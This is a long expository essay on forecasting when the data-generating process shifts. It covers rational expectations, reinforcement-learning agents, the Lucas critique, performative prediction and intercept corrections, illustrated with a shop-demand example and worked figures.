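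The blog post longandvariable, *[nerdy] Reply to Hendry and Mizon* replies to the VoxEU column. It attributes the breakdown to DSGE models with fixed parameters and fixed variances, and objects that lay readers might take the column's argument as catastrophic for rational expectations in general. Economists can and do let parameters change. *From time-varying macro-dynamics to time-varying estimates of DSGE parameters* (Theodoridis, Yates and colleagues, 2012) estimated how seven American economic series responded to monetary policy in each period and fitted a standard DSGE model to the responses. The parameters for how slowly prices and wages adjust changed a lot over time, while the rate at which households discount the future hardly changed.

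Estimates like these describe a change after it has happened. For the households in a model to anticipate a change, the economist must also specify how the parameters will change in future, for example by letting the economy switch between a few regimes with known probabilities. The households are then like the Bayesian shopkeeper, with a prior chosen by the economist. A model with regimes at 100 and 140 would handle the shop's shift well, but its forecasts would still be far too low after a move to 200. The reply shows that rational expectations can allow for breaks, but not that an agent can compute correct expectations for a break that nobody has put in the model.

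### Agents that keep learning

Another way to defend rational expectations is to treat them as the end point of learning. In the simplest version that Chen and colleagues describe, people estimate the mean of a variable by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest observation − old estimate).

If the gain is one divided by the number of observations so far, the estimate is the plain average of all past data. This is sensible in a stationary world, but the estimate adjusts very slowly after a break. After 400 days of demand around 100 and then 100 days around 140, the estimate has only reached 108, and one-day forecasts are still 16 units too low. A constant gain of 0.05 closes half of the gap in about 14 days, but the estimate never settles, and in the shop it would keep wobbling by a unit or two. A larger gain would speed up the adjustment but also make the estimate noisier.

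Learning reduces the later errors but not the first ones. It helps most if the time between breaks is long compared with the time the agent needs to learn. Hendry and Mizon add that the process may shift again while the agent is learning, and that in an economy where many agents are learning, their learning changes the process.

Two studies put reinforcement learners into small monetary models. Their algorithms are several years old, so the results are better evidence about earlier systems than about current ones.

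Chen and colleagues asked whether such a learner can find rational expectations. Their household chose how much to consume, work and save in bonds, and knew nothing about the economy beyond what it observed and the reward it received. The model had two steady states, one at the central bank's inflation target and one with low inflation and interest rates close to zero. Households that learn by the averaging rule can reach an equilibrium only under certain combinations of monetary and fiscal policy, but the reinforcement learner reached one under every combination. It began by behaving randomly and ended up at one of the steady states. However, the policy rules stayed the same while it learned, and each training episode began from a random state in the region of interest. The experiment shows that a learner can approach rational expectations in a stable economy with wide experience, but it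 doesn't test what happens when the rules change.

Shi (2022), in *Can an AI agent hit a moving target?*, tested this with a household that learned how much to save and how much money to hold each period under an inflation target of 2 per cent. Holding more money lowered the cost of making purchases, but inflation eroded its value. The household learned to spend about 0.17 of its money holdings per period, close to the rational-expectations value. The target then rose to 10 per cent without announcement. The rational-expectations value at the new target was 0.32, so the household should have held much less money relative to its spending.

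Instead the household went on holding nearly the same amount, and its consumption fell by 40 per cent. It changed its behaviour only after about 600 to 700 periods, when consumption recovered and the ratio moved towards 0.32. Inflation became volatile for a while because the household's change in money demand moved prices. Shi's discount factor of 0.99 is typical of quarterly models, and if each period is a quarter, 600 periods is 150 years. Shi concludes that these learners are less likely to make systematic mistakes than people in older models with fixed forecasting rules. That is true in the long run, but consuming 40 per cent less for several hundred periods is a systematic mistake by any ordinary standard.

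Shi also compared households that explored to different degrees by trying random actions. The one that explored most adjusted first and earned the highest average reward around the change, and the one that explored least adjusted last. The household with the middle level of exploration did best over the entire simulation, since random actions lower rewards when nothing changes. The learning method may also have contributed to the delay, because each household learned from random samples of its stored experience, and just after the shift almost all of that experience came from the old regime. Shi mentions other ways of sampling, such as favouring recent experience, but did not compare them.

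Developers can also prepare an agent by training it in many environments. If the shop's agent trained in simulated shops with mean demand from 80 to 150, and could see recent sales, it might learn to estimate the current mean from a few days of demand. It could then adapt to a shift to 140 without changing its parameters. In effect, the choice of training environments gives the agent a prior over breaks.

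Shi's second experiment offers some evidence for this, though from repeated experience instead of deliberate variety. One household had never lived through a change in the inflation target, another had done so once and a third twice. When the target rose again from 2 to 10 per cent, the inexperienced household took about 1,000 periods to reach consumption similar to that of the others, which adjusted sooner and more smoothly. But the earlier shifts resembled the new one, so the experiment supports training on the kinds of change one expects and provides little evidence about other kinds. There would be no particular reason to expect an agent with simulated means up to 150 to cope with a mean of 200.

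### Expectations that people could actually form

Recent criticism of rational expectations applies even without a break. Moll criticizes the assumption in macroeconomic models where households differ in income and wealth. Interest rates in these models depend on how wealth is distributed across the population, so a household with rational expectations must forecast that entire distribution to predict future rates, for example when considering a mortgage. The resulting equations are hard to solve even on economists' best computers, and Moll finds it implausible that ordinary households solve them. He proposes that households in the models forecast prices directly.

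He sets three criteria for a replacement. It should be easy to compute, it should fit the evidence on what people actually expect, and its expectations should respond to how the modelled economy behaves. Under the third criterion, beliefs should be approximately right in a stationary environment with a long record. In unfamiliar situations such as the Covid pandemic, where even the best econometricians would struggle to identify the process, he allows beliefs to be further from the truth but still requires them to respond to changes in policy. One can reasonably ask about the same of a deployed agent. It should predict accurately while the process lasts and respond when the process changes, but it need not understand the process or the change perfectly.

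Moll and co-authors have since used reinforcement learning to build one such alternative. In *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), households know their own budgets and the risks to their own incomes, but learn how prices behave from simulated histories of the economy. They base their decisions only on current prices or a short price history. The method solved a standard model with unequal households in 55 seconds and produced nearly the same dynamics as rational expectations. A harder model with sticky prices took about three minutes.

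The households' expectations agree statistically with what happens in the simulated economy, even though the households ignore most of the available information. Economists call this a restricted perceptions equilibrium. Yang and colleagues don't present it as a realistic account of how people learn, and acknowledge that the expectations may be wrong about events the households have rarely observed. A break that never occurred in the simulations is such an event, so these households would keep expecting prices to behave as they did before it, just as the shop's agent keeps using its mean of 100.

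## When the world responds to the agent

In the example so far, mean demand has risen from 100 to 140 for reasons unrelated to the shop's agent. A competitor might have closed, and demand would have risen whatever the agent forecast or ordered. But an agent can also cause a shift. If it starts cutting the price every Friday, some customers will put off their Thursday shopping, and sales on both days will differ from those in the records it learned from.

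When an outside event causes a shift, the new mean stays the same while the agent learns it, but if the agent caused the shift, correcting its forecast or policy may change people's behaviour again. The shop may not be able to identify the cause from sales figures alone, but it could test for it by going back to the old policy for a while. The old pattern should return if the agent caused the shift, but not if the cause was a competitor closing. The test would be slower and less conclusive if customers have long memories.

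### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that economists could not rely on models estimated under one policy to predict the effects of another. His argument runs as follows:

1. The relations in an econometric model reflect people's decisions, which depend on what they expect.
2. What people expect depends partly on the policy in force.
3. A new policy changes their expectations, and with them their decisions.
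4. Relations estimated under the old policy therefore need not hold under the new one.

When the shop's manager cut prices on irregular days, a price cut added 10 units. Suppose the agent now cuts the price every Friday, and customers move 6 units of their Thursday purchases to Friday. The cut then adds 16 units on Friday and removes 6 on Thursday, so the old estimate is wrong for both days. An agent that retrained on Friday sales alone would put the effect at 16 and conclude that it should cut prices more often.

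Hendry disputes several of Lucas's assumptions. People who have learned that they cannot foresee breaks may use a break-resistant predictor, such as the rule that the next change will equal the last one. Under a new policy, this rule gives new forecasts but does not itself change. A model that uses the latest change to represent people's expectations can therefore keep its parameters. Customers who always expect tomorrow's price to equal today's never wait for Friday, so the effect of a price cut stays at 10 units. Hendry allows an exception for "gear changes", such as a drift in a variable's growth rate, which may lead people to adopt a different rule.

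He also thinks Lucas confuses a change in the policy rule with a new value of the policy variable under the same rule. A model that includes the policy variable already handles new values, and a new rule does not necessarily change the model. Lucas's argument also assumes people can work out the new structure of the economy, which they can hardly do when they do not foresee the breaks.

Hendry regards forecast failure as poor evidence that people have reacted to a new policy in the way Lucas described, because such failure usually comes from location shifts.

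This last argument gives a planner little reassurance, as Hendry's own simulation shows. He generated 120 periods of data from a two-variable system, reversing the sign of almost every coefficient halfway through but keeping the means at zero. In 1,000 repetitions, the tests detected the break less than a quarter of the time, even with critical values for a known break date. A model fitted to the whole sample mixed the two regimes, and some of its estimated responses to shocks had the wrong sign. Hendry expects policy changes to expose such faults quickly, because most of them shift a mean, but he admits that this is "cold comfort" to anyone who has had to live with the wrong policy.

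Hendry's point about break-resistant rules also depends on the policy. A customer who expects today's price to last is wrong every Thursday, always in the same direction. Lucas and Prescott objected to this kind of persistent, easily corrected mistake. Hendry's reply is strong when policy changes are rare and irregular, but weaker when an agent repeats the same behaviour for months, because people then have plenty of data to learn it from.

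### Interventions too small to notice

A policymaker might avoid the Lucas critique by making only modest policy changes. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) count Eric Leeper and Tao Zha among the pioneers of a method that treats each policy move as a surprise, so that the public still expects the old policy rule and the old estimates still apply. Kitagawa and Martinalli cite later work that considers this method sensible for modest interventions over short horizons. People would eventually notice large or long interventions and adjust.

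Their own application shows how easily a planner can exceed this limit. Using data up to the end of 2005, they computed the best path for American interest rates over the next eight quarters. The path required large surprises in consecutive quarters, which they acknowledge makes it less believable that the public would keep being surprised. A planner that finds a profitable relation has a reason to exploit it heavily, and heavy use makes the relation unreliable. For example, a planner could fairly safely make one unexpected price cut, but not one every week.

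An alternative is to announce the policy. Kitagawa and Martinalli describe recent methods that predict the effects of announced policies and are robust to the Lucas critique for a large class of linear models. These methods require the researcher to measure how the economy responds to several distinct kinds of policy shock.

### Performative prediction

Sometimes the forecast itself changes the outcome. If a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the traffic becomes heavy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced a framework for such cases in machine learning. It rests on a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that appear after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. Two definitions follow from it:

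- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that its deployment produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average loss when we judge every model on the data that it would itself produce.

In repeated retraining, developers fit the best model to the data that the current model produced, deploy it, collect new data and start again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a unique stable model if

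ε < γ/β.

The constants have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε × d. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability must travel, by the shortest route, to turn one into the other.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of θ. With a large γ, the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, so new data move the minimum less.
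- β limits how fast the slope of the loss with respect to θ can change when either the data or θ changes.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever this ratio is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if the loss lacks the minimum curvature, if its slope can change arbitrarily fast, or if ε exceeds γ/β.

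### One case that converges and one that diverges

Suppose the shop publishes its forecast, and customers who dislike crowds stay away when the forecast is high. For simplicity, assume demand has no persistence. The agent learns only θ, the mean daily demand, and retrains each month on the previous month's sales. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β both equal 1, so retraining converges if ε is below 1.

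With a weak response, mean demand is 150 − 0.5θ, so ε is 0.5. With a strong response, it is 220 − 1.2θ, so ε is 1.2. In both cases the stable forecast is 100. Starting from 110 and ignoring noise, the forecasts are:

| Month | Weak response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 95 | 88 |
| 3 | 102.5 | 114.4 |
| 4 | 98.75 | 82.7 |
| 5 | 100.6 | 120.7 |

The distance from 100 halves every month in the weak case and grows by a fifth every month in the strong case. In the strong case, the forecasts keep getting worse even though each new model fits the previous month's sales perfectly.

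Smaller updates can solve this problem. If the agent moves only halfway towards last month's mean, the forecasts under the strong response are 110, 99 and 100.1. Smaller updates don't help if customers are strongly attracted to busy shops. With mean demand of 1.5θ − 50, the stable forecast is again 100, but a forecast of 110 produces demand of 115. Any step towards 115 takes the forecast further from 100.

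Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on credit records, with simulated loan applicants who changed features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. Because the researchers specified how the applicants would respond, the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't measure how strongly real applicants respond.

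### Accuracy through influence

In the shop example, the stable forecast is also optimal because the forecast changes only the mean of demand. The stable and optimal forecasts differ in an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, with a commercial setting and specific numbers added. An agent predicts which customers will buy a product and shows it more prominently to likely buyers. It forecasts a purchase probability of 0.5 + θ for the more interested half of its customers and 0.5 − θ for the rest. The true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.1θ and 0.3 − 0.1θ.

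At the stable θ of 0.222, the agent forecasts that 72.2 per cent of the interested customers will buy, and 72.2 per cent do. At the optimal θ of 0.25, it forecasts 75 per cent, but only 72.5 per cent buy. The second forecast is biased, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.2000 instead of 0.2006) because the exaggeration makes customers a little more predictable.

In their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering* and distinguish it from *learning*, which means fitting the data as they are. A developer who rewards an agent for accuracy after deployment may therefore also reward it for influencing people. The gain here is tiny. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when sensitivity is low and the loss has enough curvature, but without such conditions they can be far apart. Perdomo's *Revisiting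 the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can match the outcomes it causes across every group of cases and still have the highest possible loss after deployment.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never contradict it. Those data are enough to check that the model is stable, but generally not to determine how well another model would do once deployed.

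### Stable points and rational expectations

The idea of a forecast that accounts for its own effects is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even if people react to it. Such a forecast exists if the outcome lies in a bounded range and varies continuously with the forecast. Muth drew on this work when he proposed rational expectations.

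For Muth's suppliers, the long-run average price is both the rational-expectations equilibrium and the stable point, which shows how close the two ideas are. But suppliers who start elsewhere and always expect the last price again will never reach it. If they first expect a price 10 pounds above average, they will next expect 10 below, then 10 above again, because εβ/γ is exactly 1. An economist who assumes rational expectations places the suppliers at the equilibrium from the start, whereas the theory of performative prediction also covers whether retraining would take them there.

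A stable model only has to be the best of the models the developers considered. If the shop's agent can learn only one mean for the whole week, that mean can be stable and still be too low every Saturday. Customers or suppliers with rational expectations who knew the day of the week would not make this mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that people may change their features as well as their outcomes, as the loan applicants did. They also say that in machine learning the influence comes from many individual predictions instead of one forecast for the whole economy.

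Neither concept protects an agent from an outside change. Perdomo and colleagues assume the distribution map stays the same over time. Suppose a competitor closes and the weak response becomes 210 − 0.5θ. The stable forecast rises from 100 to 140, but demand jumps to 160 in the first month because customers are still reacting to the old forecast of 100. Monthly retraining then produces forecasts of 160, 130 and 145 on the way to 140. An engineer who saw only these figures might think the market had become unstable, although there was only one outside change.

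### When no single model is stable

If people respond abruptly to a forecast, there may be no stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools in Wisconsin that offer help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Pupils just below the cutoff graduate much more often than those just above it. In an extreme version, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half, and 0 otherwise. A model retrained on the latest outcome then alternates between forecasting 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo also cite a hardness result showing that, even where a stable model exists, finding it can be computationally intractable when εβ/γ is above 1.

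They solve this by choosing at random among the successive models of a *no-regret* algorithm. The average loss of such an algorithm eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever the data. Farina and Perdomo prove that the resulting mixture is approximately stable however people respond. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is a no-regret algorithm if the loss has enough curvature. In the shop with the strong response, this retraining gives forecasts of 110, 88, 101.2, 100.3 and 100.1.

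Stability in this sense guarantees little about accuracy. In the extreme example, the forecasts settle near one half while the outcomes are always 0 or 1, so every forecast is wrong by about one half. The theorem also requires bounded losses. If the shop that attracts crowds capped its forecasts at 200, the forecast could climb to 200 and stay there while demand was 250. That forecast would count as stable because no permitted forecast would do better. Retraining on all past data also makes an agent slow to react to an outside shift, so how much past data it should use depends partly on whether the agent caused the change.

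Randomising is not always necessary. Under the restrictive conditions of the earlier theory, a stable mixture can be converted into a single stable model, as Farina and Perdomo show in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026).

### Policies that change the rules

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect the next state through fixed probabilities. In performative reinforcement learning, those probabilities and the rewards also depend on the agent's deployed policy. A shop's Friday discounts, for example, change how customers respond to prices on the other days of the week. A policy is stable if it is the best one for the environment that its deployment creates.

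Earlier guarantees required small changes in policy to have small effects on the environment. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) studies what a mixture of policies can achieve without this assumption. The answer depends on how one measures the gain from switching to another policy. *Local* stability weights the gain in each state by how often the deployed policy visits that state, while *global* stability uses how often the alternative policy would visit it. For example, if a shop never ends up with surplus stock under its deployed policy, local stability gives no weight to its mistakes in handling a surplus, even if an alternative policy would often lead to one.

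Mandal gives an algorithm whose local stability gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, however the environment responds. He also constructs an environment in which exact local stability is possible but every mixture misses global stability by at least a fixed amount. Global stability therefore needs a further assumption, and Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities differ between policies by at most ε_P. The global stability gap then falls to a floor of order gε_P/(1 − g)³, where g is the discount factor.

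This floor can be high. With g at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 10. If ε_P is 0.01, the formula gives a floor of 9, ignoring constant factors. Mandal also proves that no algorithm with his kind of feedback can get below a floor of the order of gε_P/(1 − g), which is 0.09 here. The lowest achievable floor is therefore somewhere between 0.09 and 9, again ignoring constant factors.

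*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises this line of research for settling for stable policies, which may be worse than the policy that performs best when its own effects on the environment are included. Mandal replies that algorithms that seek the optimal policy need additional conditions that his local result does not require.

### Agents that adapt to one another

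Several learning agents can make an environment unstable even if each would settle down alone. Suppose similar shops on one street publish demand forecasts, and each shop's demand falls by half a unit for every unit added to any of the forecasts. Each shop uses its latest demand as its next forecast. If all the forecasts start 10 units too high, the next forecasts are 5 units too low with one shop, 10 too low with two and 15 too low with three. Over repeated rounds, the error shrinks towards zero with one shop, alternates between 10 too high and 10 too low with two, and keeps growing with three.

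This agrees with an earlier condition for several players that Farina and Perdomo report. That condition requires the square root of the sum of the players' squared εβ/γ ratios to be below 1, with each ε measured against changes in all the models together. For the street, this quantity is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with one, two and three shops. Farina and Perdomo remove the condition by having every player run a no-regret algorithm. The mixture of the players' joint models is then approximately stable for any number of players. But the guarantee covers combinations of models that the players deployed at the same time, so it may not hold if each shop later draws one of its own past models independently.

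Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, study agents that learn separately while their joint policy changes the environment. In a potential game, a single function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its own policy. Sahitaj and colleagues assume that when the joint policy changes, rewards change by at most ω_r times the size of that change, and transition probabilities by at most ω_p times that size. They prove that an equilibrium then exists in which no agent could gain by changing its own policy if the environment did not change in response.

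If an agent also counts how its change would alter the environment, it may still gain up to

[ω_r + gω_p√S/(1 − g)]/(1 − g),

where S is the number of states. With g at 0.9, four states and both sensitivities at 0.01, this comes to 1.9 out of a maximum value of 10. Almost all of it comes from the transition probabilities, whose effects accumulate over time.

Sahitaj and colleagues also prove that standard learning methods come close to such an equilibrium, with an error that grows with the agents' effect on the environment. For some of these methods, the guarantee covers only the best joint policy reached during learning, which may not be the last one or the average. In simulated congestion games and a game about keeping a safe distance, the agents' effects on the environment considerably affected convergence. Natural policy gradient methods, which adjust each update according to how much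 it changes the policy's action probabilities, performed better under these effects than plain gradient ascent.

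## Differencing and intercept correction

When an outside event moves mean demand from 100 to 140, the shop's agent forecasts 20 units too few every day. It can correct this because it sees each day's error that evening. The simplest remedy is to add today's error to tomorrow's forecast, which economists call an intercept correction. Forecasters who use large models of the economy have long corrected their forecasts with such "add factors". In *Intercept corrections and structural change*, Clements and Hendry (1996) found that these corrections can reduce bias, though sometimes only by making the errors more scattered.

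### Why the old mean drops out

As before, M is the mean in the agent's model and R its persistence. The model's forecast for tomorrow is

M + R(today − M),

where "today" stands for today's demand. The error the agent has just observed is

today − M − R(yesterday − M).

Adding the two gives the corrected forecast:

today + R(today − yesterday).

M has disappeared, so it no longer matters that its value is out of date. The agent reaches the same formula by *differencing* its model, which means subtracting yesterday's version of the equation from today's. In the model, tomorrow's demand is M + R(today − M) plus noise, and today's demand is M + R(yesterday − M) plus noise. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

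tomorrow − today = R(today − yesterday) + change in the noise.

If the agent sets the change in the noise to zero, its forecast is again today + R(today − yesterday). Differencing an estimated model is therefore the same as adding its last residual to the next forecast, as Castle and colleagues show for models with many variables. Under their second interpretation of the formula, the agent in the shop uses two very recent estimates of the mean, with today's demand replacing the first M in the original rule and yesterday's demand replacing the second.

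In the shop, ignoring noise, demand rises from 100 to 120 on the first day and to 130 on the second. The uncorrected forecast for day 2 is 110, which would be a fall. The corrected forecast is 120 + 0.5 × 20 = 130, which is right. The corrected forecast for day 3 is 130 + 0.5 × 10 = 135, which is also right.

If the agent's persistence is correct, the errors of the two forecasts are

- uncorrected: (1 − r) × (current mean − M) + tomorrow's noise;
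- corrected: (1 − r) × (overnight change in the mean) + tomorrow's noise − today's noise.

A shift in the mean biases an uncorrected forecast for as long as the shift lasts. Correction limits the bias to the day the mean moves, but the forecast error then includes two days' noise instead of one.

The correction also works reasonably well when persistence changes. Suppose the intercept stays at 50 and persistence rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which moves the mean from 100 to 125. The uncorrected errors are 10, 11 and 11.6 units over the first three days and approach 12.5. The formulas in Hendry and Mizon (2012), *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, give corrected errors of 10, 1 and 0.6, although the agent still uses 0.5 for persistence.

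### Other break-resistant predictors

A break-resistant predictor stops making systematic errors soon after a location shift. The simplest is the random walk forecast, which uses today's demand as the forecast for tomorrow and needs no estimated parameters. In the shop, its errors after the shift are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 units, because it lags while demand is still climbing. A model whose estimated persistence is close to 1, like Castle and colleagues' simple autoregression for British GDP after the lockdowns, behaves almost the same way.

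A random walk forecast is always too low for a series that grows. The double-differenced device instead assumes that tomorrow's change will equal today's:

forecast = today + (today − yesterday).

If demand grows by 2 units a day and then by 5, the random walk forecast is 2 units too low every day and then 5 units too low. The double-differenced device is 3 units too low once, when growth speeds up. Hendry notes that few economic series accelerate indefinitely, so the device's forecast is usually unbiased. Today's change also reflects every influence on the series, including variables that no economist has thought of and parameters that have just changed. But it contains today's noise too, and the influences it reflects are one period old.

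Many economic models contain several variables that grow together. Suppose that demand and the number of households near the shop both grow, while the gap between demand and what the number of households would suggest tends to return to a mean μ. An equilibrium-correction model of this process is

tomorrow's growth = g + a × (today's gap − μ) + noise,

where g is average growth and a is a negative number, so a large gap slows growth. Either g or μ may shift. Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, proposed estimating such a model first and differencing it afterwards. The forecast is then

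tomorrow's growth = today's growth + a × (today's gap − yesterday's gap).

g and μ drop out, but the agent keeps its estimate of a, which it would have lost by differencing the data before estimation. The double-differenced device also omits the last term. That term averages zero, so omitting it causes no bias but makes the forecasts less accurate.

Castle and colleagues also smooth the differenced model by replacing the latest growth rate and the previous gap with averages over several periods. In the shop example, this is the same as adding the average of several recent errors to the forecast, if both averages have the same length. *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts* (Martinez, Castle and Hendry, 2022) finds that smoothing keeps most of the quick adaptation while reducing the extra variance, especially over longer horizons.

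The table compares these predictors in the shop. The last column gives the mean squared error, including noise, once demand has settled at 140.

| Predictor | Errors on days 1 to 4, without noise | Mean squared error after settling |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 425 |
| Random walk | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 | 33 |
| Double-differenced device | 20, −10, −5, −2.5 | 83 |
| Differenced model (last error added) | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 50 |
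| Smoothed over two days | 20, 10, 0, 0 | 37.5 |

The random walk has the smallest error after demand settles, even though it uses nothing the agent learned. It does worse than the differenced model on days 2 and 3, when demand is still moving. It also handles known causes badly. If today's price cut added 10 units and the price goes back up tomorrow, a random walk forecast carries those 10 units forward. An intercept correction does not, because the model already accounts for the price cut and its error contains only the unexplained part of demand.

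### What the correction costs

After the shift, correction lowers the agent's mean squared error from 425 to 50. It removes the bias, but the error now contains independent noise from two days, with a variance of 25 each. Without a shift, correction raises the mean squared error from 25 to 50.

Correction therefore pays if the squared bias exceeds 25, that is, if the bias is more than 5 units. As the one-day bias is half the change in the mean, the break-even shift is 10 units. In general it is

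standard deviation of the noise / (1 − r).

The rise of 8 units that could be mistaken for noise is below this limit. It would give a mean squared error of 16 + 25 = 41 without correction and 50 with it.

Castle and colleagues compare correction to insurance, with the extra variance as the premium. In the shop, correction adds 25 to the variance on each ordinary day, and its benefit is 375 on each day of a 40-unit shift after the first. An agent that always corrects does better overall if these shifted days make up more than one in 16.

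In Hendry and Mizon's artificial data, differencing improved forecasts when the series shifted and worsened them when it didn't. They halved the persistence of one series for five periods, which lowered its long-run mean from 50 to about 17, and then restored it. Over ten forecasts, the RMSFE was 6.6 for the original model and 5.5 for the differenced one. Excluding the first forecast, which neither model could get right, the figures were 3.8 and 2.0. In a series without a shift, differencing raised the RMSFE from 0.87 to 1.0. Each result comes from a single random draw, so the theoretical variances are a better guide to how much accuracy differencing loses when there is no shift.

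Correction can also add less variance than it did in the shop example, or even reduce it. If a model's successive errors have a correlation of c, the variance of the corrected error is 2(1 − c) times the original variance. Above a correlation of one half, correction therefore reduces the scatter as well as the bias. Errors can be this correlated if the model omits something that changes slowly, such as the weather. A careful modeller will usually have removed such correlation from the training data by adding further lags, but it may reappear after deployment.

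One-off events cause more trouble. If a coach party causes the 20 extra sales on day 1, demand should average 110 on day 2, as the uncorrected model predicts. The corrected forecast is 130, so the agent's forecast is 20 units too low on day 1 and, on average, 20 too high on day 2.

A faulty record calls for the opposite correction. Suppose the agent expected 120 sales and customers wanted 120, but the till shows 130. The faulty record raises the uncorrected forecast for the next day from 110 to 115. Adding the apparent error of 10 raises it further, to 125, while subtracting half of that error would bring it back to the correct 110. Hendry suggests that this conflict may explain many cases where differencing and intercept corrections have performed badly. A single observation can't distinguish a break from a recording error, although later revisions and more frequent data can help. In *Robust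 approaches to forecasting*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015) derive the biases and error variances of break-resistant predictors after location shifts, measurement errors and one-off impulses.

### Plans for several days

The shop's planner also needs forecasts for later days, where the bias from a shift is larger. Adding today's error once to each of these forecasts does not fully correct them. After the shift to 140, the uncorrected forecasts for the next three days are 20, 30 and 35 units too low, so adding today's error of 20 leaves them 0, 10 and 15 units too low.

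The agent should instead treat today's error as a lasting change in the intercept and add it at every step of the calculation. The addition on the first day carries over to the second with a weight of r, and so on, so the total addition h days ahead is

today's error × (1 + r + … + rʰ⁻¹) = today's error × (1 − rʰ)/(1 − r).

Today's error averages (1 − r) times the change in the mean. The correction adds (1 − rʰ)/(1 − r) times that error to the forecast for h days ahead, so the addition averages (1 − rʰ) times the change in the mean, which is exactly the bias that the shift causes. But today's error also contains noise, and the correction multiplies that noise by the same factor. When r is 0.5, the factor is 1, 1.5 and 1.75 for the first three days, and it approaches 2.

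| Days ahead | No shift, uncorrected | After the shift, uncorrected | Corrected at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 425 | 50 |
| 2 | 31 | 931 | 88 |
| 3 | 33 | 1,258 | 109 |
| Far ahead | 33 | 1,633 | 133 |

The figures are mean squared errors, and those in the last column apply with or without a shift. The extra error and the benefit both grow with the horizon. Because the bias and the extra noise grow by the same factor, the break-even shift remains 10 units on every day of the plan.

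High persistence makes the correction much riskier. With r at 0.9, the 40-unit shift causes a bias of 26 units ten days ahead. The correction removes this bias but multiplies the noise in today's error by 6.5, to a standard deviation of about 33 units. The break-even shift is now 50 units, so the agent would do better not to correct its forecasts.

Chevillon (2008), in *Multi-Step Forecasting in the Presence of Location Shifts*, analyses an alternative for longer horizons. To correct a three-day forecast, the agent adds the error of the three-day forecast it made three days ago. On the third evening after the shift, this error averages 35 units, which is the correction needed. The mean squared error is then about 66, compared with 109 when the agent adds its one-day error at every step. The drawback is that the correction is too small on the first two evenings. On the first, the old three-day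 forecast has missed by only 20 units, so a bias of 15 remains, and on the second a bias of 5 remains. In Chevillon's general result, the bias is zero once the time since the break is long enough relative to the horizon.

An agent can also produce a three-day forecast in two ways. An *iterated* forecast applies the one-day rule three times. A *direct* forecast uses a separate rule, estimated from pairs of observations three days apart. The two agree when the model is right and its parameters are known, but they can differ if the agent estimated its rules from data that already contained a shift. Direct estimation drops some of the oldest observations and so gives slightly more weight to the new mean. For example, with 100 days of data, of which 20 come after the shift, a ten-day direct rule gives the recent period a weight of about 22 per cent in its intercept instead of 20.

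In Chevillon's simulations of a series with persistence 0.5, iterated forecasts were less biased when the shift was recent, but direct forecasts were less biased once slightly more than a fifth of the sample came after the shift, if the horizon was not too long. Chevillon (2016), in *Multistep Forecasting in the Presence of Location Shifts*, also reports that the benefits of direct forecasts increase with the horizon.

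Chevillon then compared the methods on 22 quarterly series of output, inflation and interest rates from six large economies, at four horizons. Iterated forecasts with an intercept correction were the most accurate in 40 of the 88 cases, direct forecasts with a correction in 31, and uncorrected direct forecasts in 13. Uncorrected iterated forecasts were the most accurate in only four cases, all for German interest rates, where the estimated breaks were unusually recent.

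These counts probably exaggerate the advantage of the alternatives. Chevillon reports average ratios of the iterated method's error to each alternative's, and such averages can exceed 1 even when two methods are equally good. If one method's error is twice the other's in one period and half of it in the next, the average ratio is 1.25. One reported average is 79, which suggests that a few very lucky forecasts had a large influence. Chevillon also cites a study of 171 American series that strongly favoured iterated forecasts, and points out that the American economy had no massive shifts during that period.

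### Two tests on British data

Castle and colleagues tested the corrections on two British series around the 2008 recession. For annual GDP growth, they corrected the autoregression whose quarterly forecasts had been too optimistic from early 2008 to mid-2011. They also used a vector autoregression, which forecasts growth, inflation and the interest rate from the past values of all three. For unemployment, they estimated models on annual data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast each year from 2009 to 2014. All the forecasts were for one period ahead.

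| Series | Model | RMSFE, uncorrected | RMSFE, corrected or differenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Autoregression | 1.646 | 0.980 |
| GDP growth | Vector autoregression | 2.035 | 1.144 |
| Unemployment | Vector autoregression | 0.901 | 1.101 |
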